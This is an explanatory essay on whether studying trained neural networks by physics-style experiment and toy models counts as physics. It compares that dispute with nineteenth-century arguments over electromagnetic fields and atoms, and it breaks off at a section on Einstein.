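# Studying neural networks with the methods of physics, and the dispute over whether that is physics

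## What it means to study a neural network as a physicist would

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple connected units. Chatbots, image generators and translation programs run on such functions. Engineers decide how the units are connected, but nobody writes out the rules that the finished network follows. Some researchers have therefore started to study finished networks roughly as physicists study nature. They record regularities, run controlled experiments, build simplified models and look for laws and mechanisms. Several of them call this work "physics of AI". Others reply that it is computer science, engineering, mathematics or perhaps a sort of biology.

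The dispute mixes two questions: whether the methods yield explanations and predictions that hold up, and whether the work should be called physics. A person can consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second.

### How a network comes to do anything

Each unit in a network takes in numbers, multiplies each one by an adjustable number, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as "replace anything below zero with zero". It then passes the result to other units. The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, also called weights. Two networks with identical wiring but different parameters can behave very differently.

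Training a network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters so that it does better on example data. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The usual training rule, gradient descent, moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

A network with a single parameter is enough to show the arithmetic. Call the parameter *w*, and let the network multiply its input by *w*. The only training example has the input 2 and the desired output 6, so the right answer is *w* = 3. Suppose that training starts from *w* = 1:

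- The output is 2, which misses by 4. Taking the square of the miss as the loss gives 16.
- The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* rises. Here it is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, and the minus sign means that a larger *w* would lower the loss.
- With a learning rate of 0.05, the step is 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, so *w* becomes 1.8.
- The output is now 3.6 and the loss has dropped to 5.76. A second step takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07.

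Further steps bring *w* as close to 3 as anyone likes. But at a learning rate of 0.3, the first step overshoots to *w* = 5.8, the loss rises to 31.36, and every later step lands further from 3. At exactly 0.25, the boundary between converging and diverging, *w* bounces between 1 and 5 forever. A large network goes through the same procedure with billions of parameters at once.

### Why visible numbers do not explain themselves

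Anyone who trains a network can print out every parameter at every step. Ziming Liu, who wrote his MIT doctoral thesis, *Enlightening Artificial Intelligence with Science*, under the physicist Max Tegmark, thinks this makes the subject easier than ordinary physics. Physicists had to wait for microscopes and telescopes, and they still do not know whether their smallest particles are the smallest that exist. In a blog post of January 2026, *What's the difference*, Liu points out that people who study neural networks already know the smallest part (a weight or a neuron), the largest whole (the network), and the training rule, which they wrote themselves. So an explanation of large-scale behaviour in terms of small-scale parts must always exist in principle. Liu admits he has "no clue" yet whether anybody can find one that is simple and useful, though he expects experiments to help.

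Suppose a network multiplies its input by one parameter and then by another. It triples its input if the parameters are 1 and 3, 2 and 1.5, or −1 and −3, so you can't tell what the network does from either parameter alone. With billions of parameters, a complete printout of the network is a bit like a list of the positions of all the molecules in a glass of water, which is accurate but of little help in explaining why water is wet. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, uses wetness as an example of an emergent property, one that arises from the interaction of parts that lack it, and argues that the abilities of neural networks arise from billions of interacting weights in a similar way. He adds that scientists barely understand either the abilities or the weaknesses of these systems.

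Designers also can't infer much about a network's internal structure from the loss they chose, so they have to look inside the trained network. For example, networks trained to label photographs develop edge detectors in their first few layers, units that respond to boundaries between light and dark, even though no term in the loss rewards detecting edges.

### Pure water and toy models

Sébastien Bubeck, who at the time led a machine-learning theory group at Microsoft Research, put the physics-style method into two steps in a talk of February 2023. Bubeck, in *Physics of AI*, proposed first to explore phenomena through controlled experiments, and then to build theories out of toy mathematical models, with reasoning that need not be fully rigorous. (A toy model is a deliberately simplified system that keeps one feature of interest and that a researcher can study completely.)

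Bubeck gave the reason for the first step a month later on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). He compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, to a waterfall, which flows every which way in summer, freezes in winter, and carries bits of stone and algae. To work out the phases of water, he said, a physicist would take a small amount of pure water into the laboratory rather than stare at a waterfall.

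Bubeck's equivalent of pure water was a study called LEGO, short for Learning Equality and Group Operations, in which his team watched transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) learn to solve simple systems of equations. As Bubeck describes it, one network trained only on equations, and a second trained on the same equations plus all of Wikipedia. By older thinking in machine learning, the first network should do better, since the second has more to learn and more to confuse it. The first network did fine on systems with three variables, the kind it had trained on, but failed on systems with four or five. The second network could solve those larger systems too.

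This is a controlled experiment, because the experimenters decided what differed between the two networks. Bubeck explained the result by saying that varied data forces a network to find more unified principles, which it can then recombine. That may well be right, but the comparison as he described it shows only that the extra text helped. Learning how it helped would require varying the text or looking inside the network.

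Bubeck's example of the second step concerns threshold units, which output zero until their input passes a certain value. His team trained a two-layer network on a simple artificial problem and worked out mathematically how such units form. The explanation involved an instability in training called the edge of stability, where gradient descent runs at about the largest learning rate it can tolerate, the counterpart of 0.25 in the example above. Engineers normally try to get rid of instability, but in the toy model it helped make the threshold units appear. This result was surprising and could be checked. Bubeck's method requires the theorist to return to the real experiment and see whether the toy model predicted anything about it.

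In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis in computer science, Ren (2025) defends theory that is "not fully rigorous" by contrasting "math-like" with "physics-like" theory. Math-like theory proves guarantees from stated assumptions. The proofs are sound, but the assumptions often don't match practice. For instance, they often assume that training runs to completion, while engineers stop when performance on held-out data stops improving. The methods also change quickly. Ren lists many variants of two popular methods for adjusting language models, and most of them work despite departing from the assumptions behind the originals. Physics-like theory uses approximate models to predict average behaviour, which makes it closer to practice but less certain. Ren wants both kinds of theory, and leans towards the physics-like kind in his own work.

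### Tycho before Newton

Liu (2025) thinks the method has not got very far. In *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, a December blog post, he compares the field to the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe spent decades in the sixteenth century recording the planets' positions. Johannes Kepler found regularities in those records, among them that the planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton then derived the ellipses from general laws of motion and gravity. Liu places the study of AI mostly at Tycho's stage, and considers even its observations primitive, since most people watch a handful of performance scores and tune their systems to raise them. He therefore considers talk of a "Newtonian mechanics" of AI premature. Four months later, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argued, more hopefully, that such a theory is already emerging, and proposed calling it learning mechanics.

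Liu wants researchers to start with phenomenology, which means carefully recording and describing regularities before there is a theory to explain them. Some known phenomena appear when models of different sizes are compared. Scaling laws are regular curves that relate a network's performance to its size and the amount of data it is trained on. In double descent, errors on new data fall, rise and then fall again as the network grows. Other phenomena appear during training. In grokking, a network starts to answer new examples correctly, rather suddenly, long after it has memorised its training examples.

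The list is short, and Liu blames publishing habits. He argues that a paper is accepted if it reports a strong gain in performance, in which case nobody asks for phenomenology, or if it tells a compelling story. One kind of compelling story shows universality, meaning that the same behaviour appears in systems that differ in their details. The edge of stability was accepted on these grounds, after demonstrations in many settings. The other kind is startling, like grokking, which no one can plan for. Everything else goes unpublished. Liu says that he has casually discarded many observations he found fascinating, and that he spends an inordinate amount of time packaging the rest for publication, including a paper on scaling that was runner-up for a best-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

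He proposes lowering the bar for publication so that researchers could share partial findings, on blogs if need be, without promising that the work is useful or complete. In return, they would keep their experiments small enough for anyone to repeat, ideally with a single file of code on an ordinary processor, and would describe each toy model from as many angles as they could. One person might then report a phenomenon, a second might connect it with something similar, and others might supply the theory and eventually a better algorithm.

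Liu bases this diagnosis on his own experience and talk among colleagues, so it is hard to know how much good phenomenology has been lost. The standard he complains about, that an effect be shown in many settings, is tedious to meet, but it filters out quirks of one network on one dataset. If researchers published many notebook-sized findings instead, the field would need some other filter.

In a further post of January 2026, *Physics of AI – How to Begin*, Liu describes a loop of experiment, observation, hypothesis and new experiment. He first asks whether the data or the model causes a phenomenon, and changes each in turn, along with the random numbers from which training starts. He claims to understand something when his predictions broadly match new results. A matching trend is sometimes enough for him, but at other times he wants numbers, as in his earlier work on grokking. That work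 found that the delay before a network groks is inversely proportional to the weight decay, a setting that pulls all parameters towards zero during training, so doubling the weight decay should halve the delay. This is an empirical law in Kepler's sense, a quantitative regularity that one can test whether or not anybody can derive it.

A harder objection comes from people who believe in ever larger models, who doubt that anything seen in a tiny network will hold in a huge one. Liu replies in *What's the difference* that a small-scale phenomenon may grow with size, shrink, or turn into a different phenomenon with the same cause. His critics expect it to shrink, and he is betting on the other two outcomes. He would side more firmly with the critics if every phenomenon turned out to shrink.

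### Three things that "physics" can mean

People who argue over whether this research is physics often mean different things by the word. Work can be physics by its subject, because it deals with matter and energy; by its method, because it follows the cycle of observation, controlled experiment, simplified model and quantitative law; or by its mathematics, because it uses equations that physicists developed for physical systems. These differences are easy to miss because work in a physics department usually fits all three senses.

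Whether work counts as physics can depend on whether physics is defined by its subject or its method. An engineer might train a network to predict the strength of steel from its recipe, and use the predictions without asking why they are right. This would be physics by subject, because steel is matter, but not by method, because the engineer isn't looking for a law or a mechanism.

LEGO is the reverse case. It applies a method that any experimental physicist would recognise to a computer program that solves school algebra.

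For mathematics without the subject matter, the classic example is the network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982 as a model of memory. Bialek (2024), in *Moving boundaries*, sets out how it works. Each unit *i* has a state σ<sub>i</sub> that is either +1 or −1, and a number J<sub>ij</sub> gives the strength of the connection between units *i* and *j*, the same in both directions. One can then assign to the whole network an "energy":

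$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{ij} J_{ij}\,\sigma_i\,\sigma_j$$

As the units update, *E* decreases until the network settles at a local minimum, and with suitable connection strengths these minima are the stored memories. Physicists know the formula for *E* from the Ising model, a simplified magnet whose atoms point up or down. *E* is an energy measurable in joules in a magnet, but in Hopfield's network it is a quantity that helps explain how a system recalls a whole pattern from a fragment.

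Ganguli applies the same mathematics to training, treating the loss as energy and the parameters as particle positions. This helps with the old puzzle of why gradient descent does not get stuck in a valley far above the best one. At the bottom of a valley, the loss rises in every direction. If each direction had an independent 50% chance of pointing uphill, twenty directions would all point uphill about once in a million tries, and a large network has billions of directions. The directions in a real network are not independent, so this is an intuition rather than a proof, but it suggests why poor valleys are rare and why there is nearly always a direction in which the loss falls.

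Hopfield saw physics as the conviction that one can take a thing apart, whether an atom or a bicycle, experiment on it and arrive at a quantitative understanding of its behaviour. The blog post *John Hopfield on what physics is* (2024) quotes his recollection that for him, as the child of two physicists, physics "was not subject matter". Someone who objects that a neural network is not a piece of nature and someone who answers by pointing to controlled experiments may therefore both be right, because the first uses "physics" to mean a subject matter and the second uses it to mean a method. Liu says that the name does not really matter, and that he would happily call his work interpretability if that term came to cover it.

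Those who call this work physics also appeal to history. Critics once doubted that electromagnetic fields, atoms or the universe as a whole were proper objects for physics, and physicists later made all three central to their subject. Tegmark argues in *Max Tegmark*, an interview on the podcast Theories of Everything, that artificial intelligence now belongs inside physics too. Defenders conclude that today's objections deserve no more weight than the earlier ones did.

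## Electromagnetism: were fields a physical explanation?

Electricity and magnetism joined mathematical physics late. In a 1976 essay, the historian Thomas Kuhn sorted the physical sciences of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries into two groups. Astronomy, mechanics and optics were "classical" sciences, old and mathematical. Electricity, magnetism and the study of heat were "Baconian" sciences, named after Francis Bacon. People who worked in them built instruments, forced nature into unusual conditions and compiled long catalogues of the results, without aiming at a theory. *Kuhn in the Cold War* (Klein, 2016) reports that Kuhn thought the two groups stayed distinct until well into the nineteenth century, and that before then the Baconian sciences were underdeveloped and practised mostly by amateurs.

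Klein is suspicious of this division. She argues that Kuhn wanted a middle ground in a Cold War quarrel over whether technology and trade had shaped science, and that he found it by claiming that they had shaped only the sciences he considered immature. The division is also blurry for electricity. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb measured a precise law of electric force in 1785, and by 1812 Siméon Denis Poisson was using it to calculate how charge spreads over a conductor. In 1820, Hans Christian Ørsted reported that an electric current turns a compass needle, and André-Marie Ampère soon found mathematical laws for the forces between currents. Electricity was therefore already part of physics by the 1850s, when the argument over fields became serious. That argument was about how a magnet can move a needle it does not touch.

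### Two accounts with the same numbers

Coulomb's law gives the force *F* between two charges, *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub>, at a distance *r* from each other:

$$F = k\,\frac{q_1 q_2}{r^2}$$

Here *k* is a constant that depends on the units. If the distance doubles, the force drops to a quarter. Newton's law of gravity has the same form, and neither law describes anything in the space between the bodies. Physicists who were content with this believed in action at a distance, or at least calculated as if they did.

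Iron filings scattered around a magnet settle into curves that run from one pole to the other. Michael Faraday, who discovered in 1831 that a moving magnet can produce a current, called these curves lines of force. They point in the direction of the force at each place and crowd together where the force is strong. He came to think that they reflected a real condition of the space around the magnet, which physicists now call a field.

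Faraday knew little mathematics, but his lines of force give the same results as Coulomb's law. Suppose that *N* lines leave a small charged ball evenly in all directions. At a distance *r*, they pass through an imaginary sphere of area 4π*r*², so *N*/(4π*r*²) lines cross each unit of area. If the force is proportional to this density, it drops to a quarter when the distance doubles, as in Coulomb's law. James Clerk Maxwell made the general point in a letter to Faraday of 9 November 1857, writing that the two camps could differ only "in form and conception not in quantity or mechanical effect".

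William Thomson of Glasgow, the future Lord Kelvin, had reached this conclusion earlier. According to the encyclopedia entry *Thomson, Sir William (Baron Kelvin of Largs)*, the French mathematician Joseph Liouville asked him to discuss the conflict between Faraday's approach and action at a distance, and Thomson tried to restate both without hypotheses about unobservable things. He had also noticed that the equations for electric attraction match those for heat flowing steadily through a solid. Heat moves along an iron bar because each bit of iron warms the next, not because the hot body acts directly on the far end. An inverse-square formula therefore couldn't show whether electricity acted directly at a distance or through the space between.

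The accounts lead to different predictions when something changes. If a force passes through the space between two bodies, it should take time to arrive. Faraday told the astronomer George Airy in March 1857 that proof of such a delay would be of "extreme value" to the question of force at a distance, though he had little hope of getting it. He looked for the delay that summer, using a rotating mirror to make very short times visible. He estimated that he could detect it over a hundred feet if magnetism travelled at about 2,574 miles a second, but he took the speed of light to be about 190,000 miles a second, 74 times as fast. By November he had put the work aside.

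### Airy and the charge of vagueness

Faraday lectured on magnetism at the Royal Institution in London in January 1855, and on 7 February Airy, the Astronomer Royal, sent a criticism of the lecture to John Barlow, the institution's secretary. Airy wrote that one magnet acts on another just as if some of its parts pulled by a string and others pushed with a stick, and that the inverse-square law gives the right numbers. He had worked out how to correct compasses on iron ships, and he said that he made this calculation all the time. He could hardly imagine that anyone who knew how well it agreed with the facts would hesitate between it and "anything so vague and varying as lines of force". He considered it a "metaphysical question" whether the influence belonged to space or to the bodies.

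The Cambridge scholar William Whewell was more sympathetic, but he had a similar worry. In his history of the sciences, he called Faraday's idea of electric action along curved lines a vague theory, and doubted that any "merely popular" view of such a difficult mathematical problem could rule out Coulomb's theory. In a letter to Faraday of 12 February 1855, he asked for more experiments and for "copious and various" diagrams to make the idea intelligible.

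Airy's letter puzzled Faraday. He told Barlow that he had never denied the inverse-square law, and that the mathematical results were the same on either view. In his letter to Airy of 9 February 1855, he made light of the speculative part of his latest paper, but added that the experimental part "contains many nuts which at present are hard to crack". In his reply to Whewell of 23 February, he claimed only that the lines of force fairly represented the facts of magnetism, and said he did not know what they might turn out to be.

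Airy had a good case on the evidence of 1855. Both accounts gave the same forces, and only one gave a formula for correcting a ship's compass. But he did not doubt that magnetism was a subject for physicists. On 7 February 1855, the same day he wrote the criticism, he also wrote to Faraday asking for help with a strange effect on the telegraph line from Greenwich to Deal. The needles in London and Tonbridge swung by thirty degrees while the Greenwich end of the wire was still unconnected.

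### A speed from a jar and a galvanometer

Maxwell supplied the mathematics that Faraday's lines had lacked. Faraday had found that a changing magnetic field produces an electric field. In 1861 and 1862, Maxwell proposed that a changing electric field also produces a magnetic field, just as a current does. He called this the displacement current. It exists even in the gap between two charged plates, where no charge crosses.

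The two effects together make a wave. In modern notation, let *E* be an electric field and *B* a magnetic field at right angles to it, both varying only along one direction *x* and with time *t*. In empty space,

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x} = -\frac{\partial B}{\partial t}, \qquad \frac{\partial B}{\partial x} = -\mu_0\varepsilon_0\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial t}$$

The equation on the left expresses Faraday's discovery, and the one on the right Maxwell's addition. The constants ε<sub>0</sub> and μ<sub>0</sub> set the strength of the forces between charges and between currents. Differentiating the left equation by *x* and substituting the right one gives

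$$\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial x^2} = \mu_0\varepsilon_0\,\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial t^2}$$

This describes a wave that travels at 1/√(μ<sub>0</sub>ε<sub>0</sub>). So anyone who measures electric and magnetic forces on a laboratory bench can work out how fast the wave should go without having seen one.

In Maxwell's day, the same speed appeared as a ratio between two units of charge, one defined by the force between charges at rest and the other by the force between currents. Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch measured this ratio in 1856. They charged a Leyden jar (an early device for storing charge), determined the charge from the repulsion it caused, and then discharged the jar through a galvanometer to measure how far the current deflected a magnet. Maxwell remarked that the experiment used light only to see the instruments.

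Their result corresponds to a speed of 310,740 kilometres per second. Hippolyte Fizeau had timed a beam of light near Paris in 1849 with a rotating toothed wheel, and Maxwell quoted his result as 314,858. The difference is

$$\frac{314{,}858 - 310{,}740}{314{,}858} \approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 per cent. Maxwell concluded that light consists of waves in the same medium that carries electric and magnetic forces.

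The match was partly luck, because both figures were too high. The electrical figure was 3.7 per cent above the modern value of 299,792 kilometres per second, and Fizeau's was 5 per cent above it. The electrical figure was also 4.3 per cent higher than Léon Foucault's more accurate 1862 measurement of 298,000. Even so, agreement this close would be a remarkable coincidence if the two quantities were unconnected.

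But the number did not prove that fields exist. Gustav Kirchhoff had already shown in 1857, starting from Weber's theory of forces at a distance, that an electrical disturbance runs along an ideal wire at about the speed of light. Hermann von Helmholtz later produced a more general theory in the same tradition. Ariew and Barker (1986), in *Duhem on Maxwell*, note that with suitable parameter values it gave the same results as Maxwell's later theories in every situation anyone could test.

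### Thomson's springs and wax

Maxwell had reached his result through a mechanical model, in which magnetism consists of spinning vortices and small particles between them act like idle wheels. Thomson loved this model but had doubts about the theory that came out of it. Silvanus Thompson's *Life of Lord Kelvin* (1910) describes the lectures on light that Thomson gave in Baltimore in 1884. His test for whether we understand a point in physics was "Can we make a mechanical model of it?" Older theories treated light as a sideways vibration of the ether, an elastic substance thought to fill all space. Thomson said the "so-called electromagnetic theory of light" seemed rather a backward step compared with such a definite motion. His listeners concluded that he had never read Maxwell's book.

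The ether had to be stiff enough to carry vibrations at 186,000 miles a second, yet planets had to move through it without slowing down. Thomson compared it to shoemakers' wax. A rod of the wax vibrates like glass, but lead bullets placed on a slab of it floating on water sink through within a few weeks. The ether might likewise behave like a solid under very fast vibrations but give way to slow pushes. He also built models of the molecules that interact with light, using rigid shells with weights on springs inside.

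Thomson knew that nature doesn't contain such springs. He said of one model that nobody should accept it as true, but that building it was still very instructive. This is a sensible use of models, since a working one shows that its assumptions are at least consistent with mechanics. But his mechanical picture also led him to guess wrongly about electrical waves. He asked his audience to imagine two metal balls connected by a wire, with a machine that electrifies them positively and negatively in turn, millions of times a second. He said this would certainly produce electrical waves, which he thought would probably be waves of compression, like sound, and travel enormously faster than light. In Maxwell's theory, they would vibrate sideways and travel at the speed of light.

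### What Hertz measured

Heinrich Hertz, a former student of Helmholtz, built something close to Thomson's imaginary machine in Karlsruhe. A history reproduced by Superphysics describes two metal sheets in the same plane, each with a stiff wire ending in a knob. An induction coil charged the sheets until a spark jumped between the knobs, and the charge then surged back and forth tens of millions of times a second. Hertz's sheets left the electric field open to the air, whereas a Leyden jar confines it to the narrow space between its metal coatings, so much of the energy escaped as radiation. His detector was a loop of wire with a tiny gap, where a faint spark showed that a wave had arrived.

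*On the process of Hertz's conversion to Hertzian waves* (Doncel, 1991) dates two of Hertz's main papers to November 1887 and February 1888. In the November paper, Hertz showed that large blocks of insulating material near the apparatus changed the sparks in the detector, as expected if a changing electric field in an insulator acts like a current. In the February paper, he compared waves in air with waves along a wire and concluded that electric action takes time to cross a room. Faraday had tried to show the same for magnetism thirty years earlier.

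Hertz then put a sheet of zinc on the end wall of a lecture hall. The reflected waves combined with the arriving ones to form a standing wave, which has fixed points where the detector's sparks die away. Half a wavelength came to 4.8 metres, so the full wavelength was 9.6 metres. Speed is wavelength times frequency, so a wave of this length travelling at the speed of light vibrates about 31 million times a second.

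Hertz's measurement of the waves' speed was weaker than popular accounts suggest. He could not measure the frequency, so he calculated it from the shape of his apparatus, and Henri Poincaré later found a mistake in the calculation. The February experiment had also given a much lower speed along the wire than in air, but Maxwell's theory requires the two to be equal. Édouard Sarasin and Lucien de la Rive repeated the work in a larger hall in Geneva and found equal speeds, so reflections from the walls in Karlsruhe had probably misled Hertz.

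Hertz had better evidence by the end of 1888, from waves about 66 centimetres long. He focused them with curved metal mirrors and bent them with a prism of pitch that weighed more than half a tonne. A screen of parallel wires blocked the waves when he held it one way and let them through when he turned it ninety degrees. A compression wave would pass equally well in both positions, so these waves had to vibrate sideways, as light does and as Maxwell's theory required.

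Hertz found it hard to say what Maxwell's theory was, because Maxwell had changed his models and assumptions over the years. He concluded in *Electric Waves* (1893), the English edition of his papers, that "Maxwell's theory is Maxwell's system of equations." On this view, Maxwell's vortices and idle wheels were optional, and any two theories that led to the same equations were the same theory.

### Duhem against models and bare equations

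The French physicist Pierre Duhem disliked both Maxwell's models and Hertz's way of doing without models. From 1893 until his death in 1916, as Ariew and Barker recount, he accused Maxwell of "incredible rashness". Duhem thought that a physicist who finds new facts must first try very carefully to derive them from accepted hypotheses, and may introduce a new quantity only when that fails. Maxwell had introduced the displacement current although no well-established observation required it.

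Duhem also thought that English physicists confused models with theories. They happily used two incompatible models of the same law, and built them, in his words, "for the pleasure of the imagination". He wanted a theory to classify the laws of physics in one coherent system that grew steadily out of earlier ones. The past mattered to him because he thought we can't tell where physics is heading from a single theory, just as we can't tell where a moving ball will land from one glimpse of it. He therefore preferred Helmholtz's theory, which led from Coulomb's laws to the electromagnetic theory of light without a break.

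This would have been bad advice for researchers, because the displacement current was correct and Maxwell proposed it well before Hertz tested it. When Duhem sent Pierre Curie his book on Maxwell, Curie replied that it would be good if French physicists showed some of that incredible rashness. But Duhem had a strong answer to Hertz. He argued that a physicist learns nothing from an equation without rules that connect its letters to measurable quantities, and that those rules come from the theory behind the equation.

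### What the critics disputed, and what changed

These critics disputed whether fields, or Maxwell's equations for them, were a proper explanation, but none denied that electricity and magnetism belonged to physics. Airy wanted physicists to treat magnetism as they treated gravity. Thomson spent much of his career on electrical measurement, and objected to the electromagnetic theory of light because he wanted more mechanics in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, Duhem hoped to derive electricity, magnetism, and the rest of physics and chemistry from the principles of thermodynamics. Airy came closest to putting something outside physics when he called the role of space metaphysical, but he was judging only one question about magnetism. The case therefore gives little support to the claim that physicists once turned away a whole subject, as some now want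 to turn away neural networks.

Physicists changed their minds about what an explanation has to contain. They came to define the electric field at a point as the force on a small charge placed there, divided by the charge, and the magnetic field by the force on a moving charge. These definitions connect the symbols to measurements, as Duhem had demanded, but leave open what the field is made of. This might have disappointed Maxwell. Ariew and Barker read his work as an unfinished attempt to explain electromagnetism by real structures in a fluid ether, and they say that he and his followers considered his vortices possible descriptions of what was there.

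Thomson kept looking for his model. In 1896, at a celebration of his fifty years as a professor, he described his efforts with the word "failure" and said he knew no more about electric and magnetic force than when he had started teaching. When he published the Baltimore lectures in 1904, he admitted that his elastic ether could explain everything about light that didn't involve magnetism, but no magnetic effects. A year later, Albert Einstein's theory of relativity made the ether superfluous. By then most physicists were using the field equations and had stopped demanding a mechanical model to explain them, although nobody had ever produced a satisfactory one.

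## Atomic theory: could unseen particles belong to physics?

In 1905, Einstein published both his theory of relativity, which made the ether unnecessary, and a way to count molecules with a microscope. By then chemists had used the idea of atoms for a century, and physicists had built a theory of gases on it, but some eminent scientists still regarded atoms as a convenient fiction or as metaphysics.

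### Atoms as bookkeeping

John Dalton's atomic theory of 1808 explained why substances combine in fixed proportions by weight. One gram of hydrogen combines with eight grams of oxygen to make water. Dalton assumed that a particle of water contains one atom of each, which would make an oxygen atom eight times as heavy as a hydrogen atom (his own rough figure was seven). If the particle contains two hydrogen atoms, as chemists now hold, an oxygen atom is sixteen times as heavy. Both assumptions fit the measured ratio of eight to one, so weighing could not decide between them. A cautious chemist could therefore keep the table of combining weights and drop the atoms without losing any result he could check by weighing. Jean-Baptiste Dumas told his students in Paris in 1836 that he would erase the word "atom" from science if he could, because it went beyond experience.

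Atoms also had an awkward origin in philosophy. Greek philosophers and their seventeenth-century successors had argued for them from general ideas about what matter must be like, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century* classes both versions as metaphysics. J. J. Thomson, who identified the electron in 1897, said in his lecture *The Atomic Theory* (1914) that the idea had made no progress for two thousand years because nobody knew any facts that could test it.

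By the 1860s physicists had something better, the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as many moving, colliding molecules and its heat as the energy of their motion. Maxwell deduced from it that the viscosity of a gas, its resistance to flow, should not depend on its density. This seemed odd even to him, but he and his wife Katherine confirmed it by experiment. Physicists also estimated the size of molecules in several ways, and the editors of the Einstein Papers note that the results often agreed surprisingly well.

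But a sceptic in 1880 could point to a failed prediction as well as to philosophy, because the theory got the heat capacities of gases wrong. It takes more heat to warm a gas that is free to expand than one in a sealed container, and the theory predicts the ratio of the two amounts from the number of independent ways a molecule can move. A molecule that can travel in three directions and spin about three axes has six, which gives a ratio of (6 + 2)/6, or 1.33, but the measured ratio for air is about 1.4. Letting the molecules vibrate as well made the prediction worse. Maxwell called this the greatest difficulty the molecular theory had met, and physicists needed quantum theory to resolve it.

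### Mach's economy of thought

According to the encyclopedia entry *Mach, Ernst*, the Austrian physicist Ernst Mach accepted the atomic theory and the kinetic theory of gases, at least as working hypotheses, in his 1863 textbook for medical students. He soon turned against them. In an 1882 address, *The Economical Nature of Physical Inquiry*, he argued that the purpose of science is to save thought. For example, the formula *d* = ½*gt*² replaces an endless table of how far a stone has fallen after one second (4.9 metres), two seconds (19.6 metres) and so on. In Mach's view, a law of nature is a condensed report of the facts and contains nothing more.

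Mach applied the same idea to things. Sodium can be a silvery metal, a violet vapour or a yellow glow, and he considered "sodium" a handy label for all these appearances and the transitions between them. He thought an atom was also a label, which had to remain "a tool for representing phenomena", like a mathematical function. Physicists who mistook it for a reality behind the phenomena were, in his view, replacing the old demons and spirits with "a mechanical mythology".

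Mach accepted some things that can't be seen. If you clamp a long elastic rod in a vice and pluck it, you can see it swing. As you shorten the rod, the swing becomes a blur and then a musical note. Mach accepted that the rod still vibrates, because the idea of vibration carries over step by step and keeps predicting what happens. The idea of atoms hadn't been extended from visible things in this way. Physicists had invented atoms to explain what they observed, and had given them properties that no visible body has.

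In the same address, Mach argued that the psychology of the senses uses the method of physics and is even "a part of physics". He disagreed with the atomists about what a physicist may claim to exist, but he would have counted far more subjects as physics than most physicists would today.

### Ostwald's world without matter

Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the founders of physical chemistry, went further than Mach. In a speech at Lübeck in 1895, he proposed to explain nature by energy and its transformations alone, a programme known as energetics. He said that someone struck with a stick feels the energy of the blow, not the stick. He considered matter just a group of energies in one place, so science could do without both matter and atoms. He drew some encouragement from thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, which made accurate predictions without assuming that molecules exist. Duhem had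 similar hopes for thermodynamics.

Ostwald also argued from the direction of time. The equations of mechanics work equally well backwards, so in a purely mechanical world a tree could shrink into a seed. Trees never do this, so he concluded that the world is not mechanical.

Ludwig Boltzmann, the leading theorist of gases, attacked energetics at Lübeck and again in print in 1896. One of his objections was that the conservation of energy doesn't determine how things move. For a ball thrown through the air, it gives the speed at each height but not the direction. To get the path, an energeticist had to add assumptions that amounted to bringing mechanics back in. This was a serious problem for a programme that was supposed to replace mechanics, but it wasn't evidence for atoms.

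Declining health was a more likely cause of Boltzmann's suicide in 1906 than such opponents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann’s Work in Statistical Physics*. The entry reports no evidence that his colleagues ignored him and points out that he often started the quarrels himself. Popular accounts sometimes present him instead as a lonely genius whom his opponents drove to suicide.

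### Gases that run backwards

Josef Loschmidt had put the problem of time more precisely in 1876. He was Boltzmann's friend and no enemy of atoms, having made one of the first good estimates of the size of an air molecule. His target was a theorem of 1872, in which Boltzmann defined a quantity *H* for a gas:

$$H = \int f \ln f \, d^3v$$

Here *f* describes how many molecules have each velocity *v*. Boltzmann argued that collisions can only lower *H*, until the gas settles into equilibrium. A falling *H* corresponds to a rising entropy, and the second law of thermodynamics says that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. Boltzmann therefore seemed to have derived the second law from the mechanics of molecules.

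Loschmidt asked what would happen if every molecule in a gas suddenly reversed its velocity. If the gas had spread from one corner of a box to fill it, the molecules would retrace their paths and gather in the corner again. The laws of mechanics allow this. So for every motion in which entropy rises, there is another in which it falls, and mechanics alone cannot rule out the second kind.

Boltzmann granted this in 1877 and replied by counting arrangements of molecules. If a box holds 100 molecules, each in either the left half or the right, only one arrangement has all of them on the left, while about 10<sup>29</sup> have fifty on each side. The chance of finding all 100 on the left is 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>, or roughly 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. It is far smaller for a cubic centimetre of air, which contains some 27 billion billion molecules. Loschmidt's reversed states exist, but they are so rare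 that nobody should expect to observe one, and the second law is therefore a statement about what is overwhelmingly probable.

In *Boltzmann's reply to the Loschmidt paradox*, Darrigol (2021) admits that the reply has baffled many readers because its language is imprecise and it leaves assumptions unproven, but he thinks it contains the essentials of the correct answer. Boltzmann noticed that the counting applies to the past as well as the future, so it can't explain why the world was ever in an improbable state.

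Ernst Zermelo, a young mathematician in Berlin, raised a different objection in 1896. Henri Poincaré had proved that an isolated mechanical system in a finite space will almost always return eventually to a state as close as you like to its starting state. If a gas is such a system, its entropy must eventually decrease. Boltzmann accepted the theorem and asked how long this would take. If the 100 molecules took up a new random arrangement every billionth of a second, they would all be on the left about once in forty trillion years. For a cubic centimetre of air, the number of years would have more than a trillion digits. Boltzmann compared Zermelo to a gambler who decides that his die is loaded because he has never seen it come up one a thousand times in a row, which he has calculated a fair die can do.

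These were good replies, but they meant that the second law would look the same whether or not molecules existed. A difference should show up only where few molecules are involved, since small groups of molecules constantly depart from the average.

### Einstein's formula

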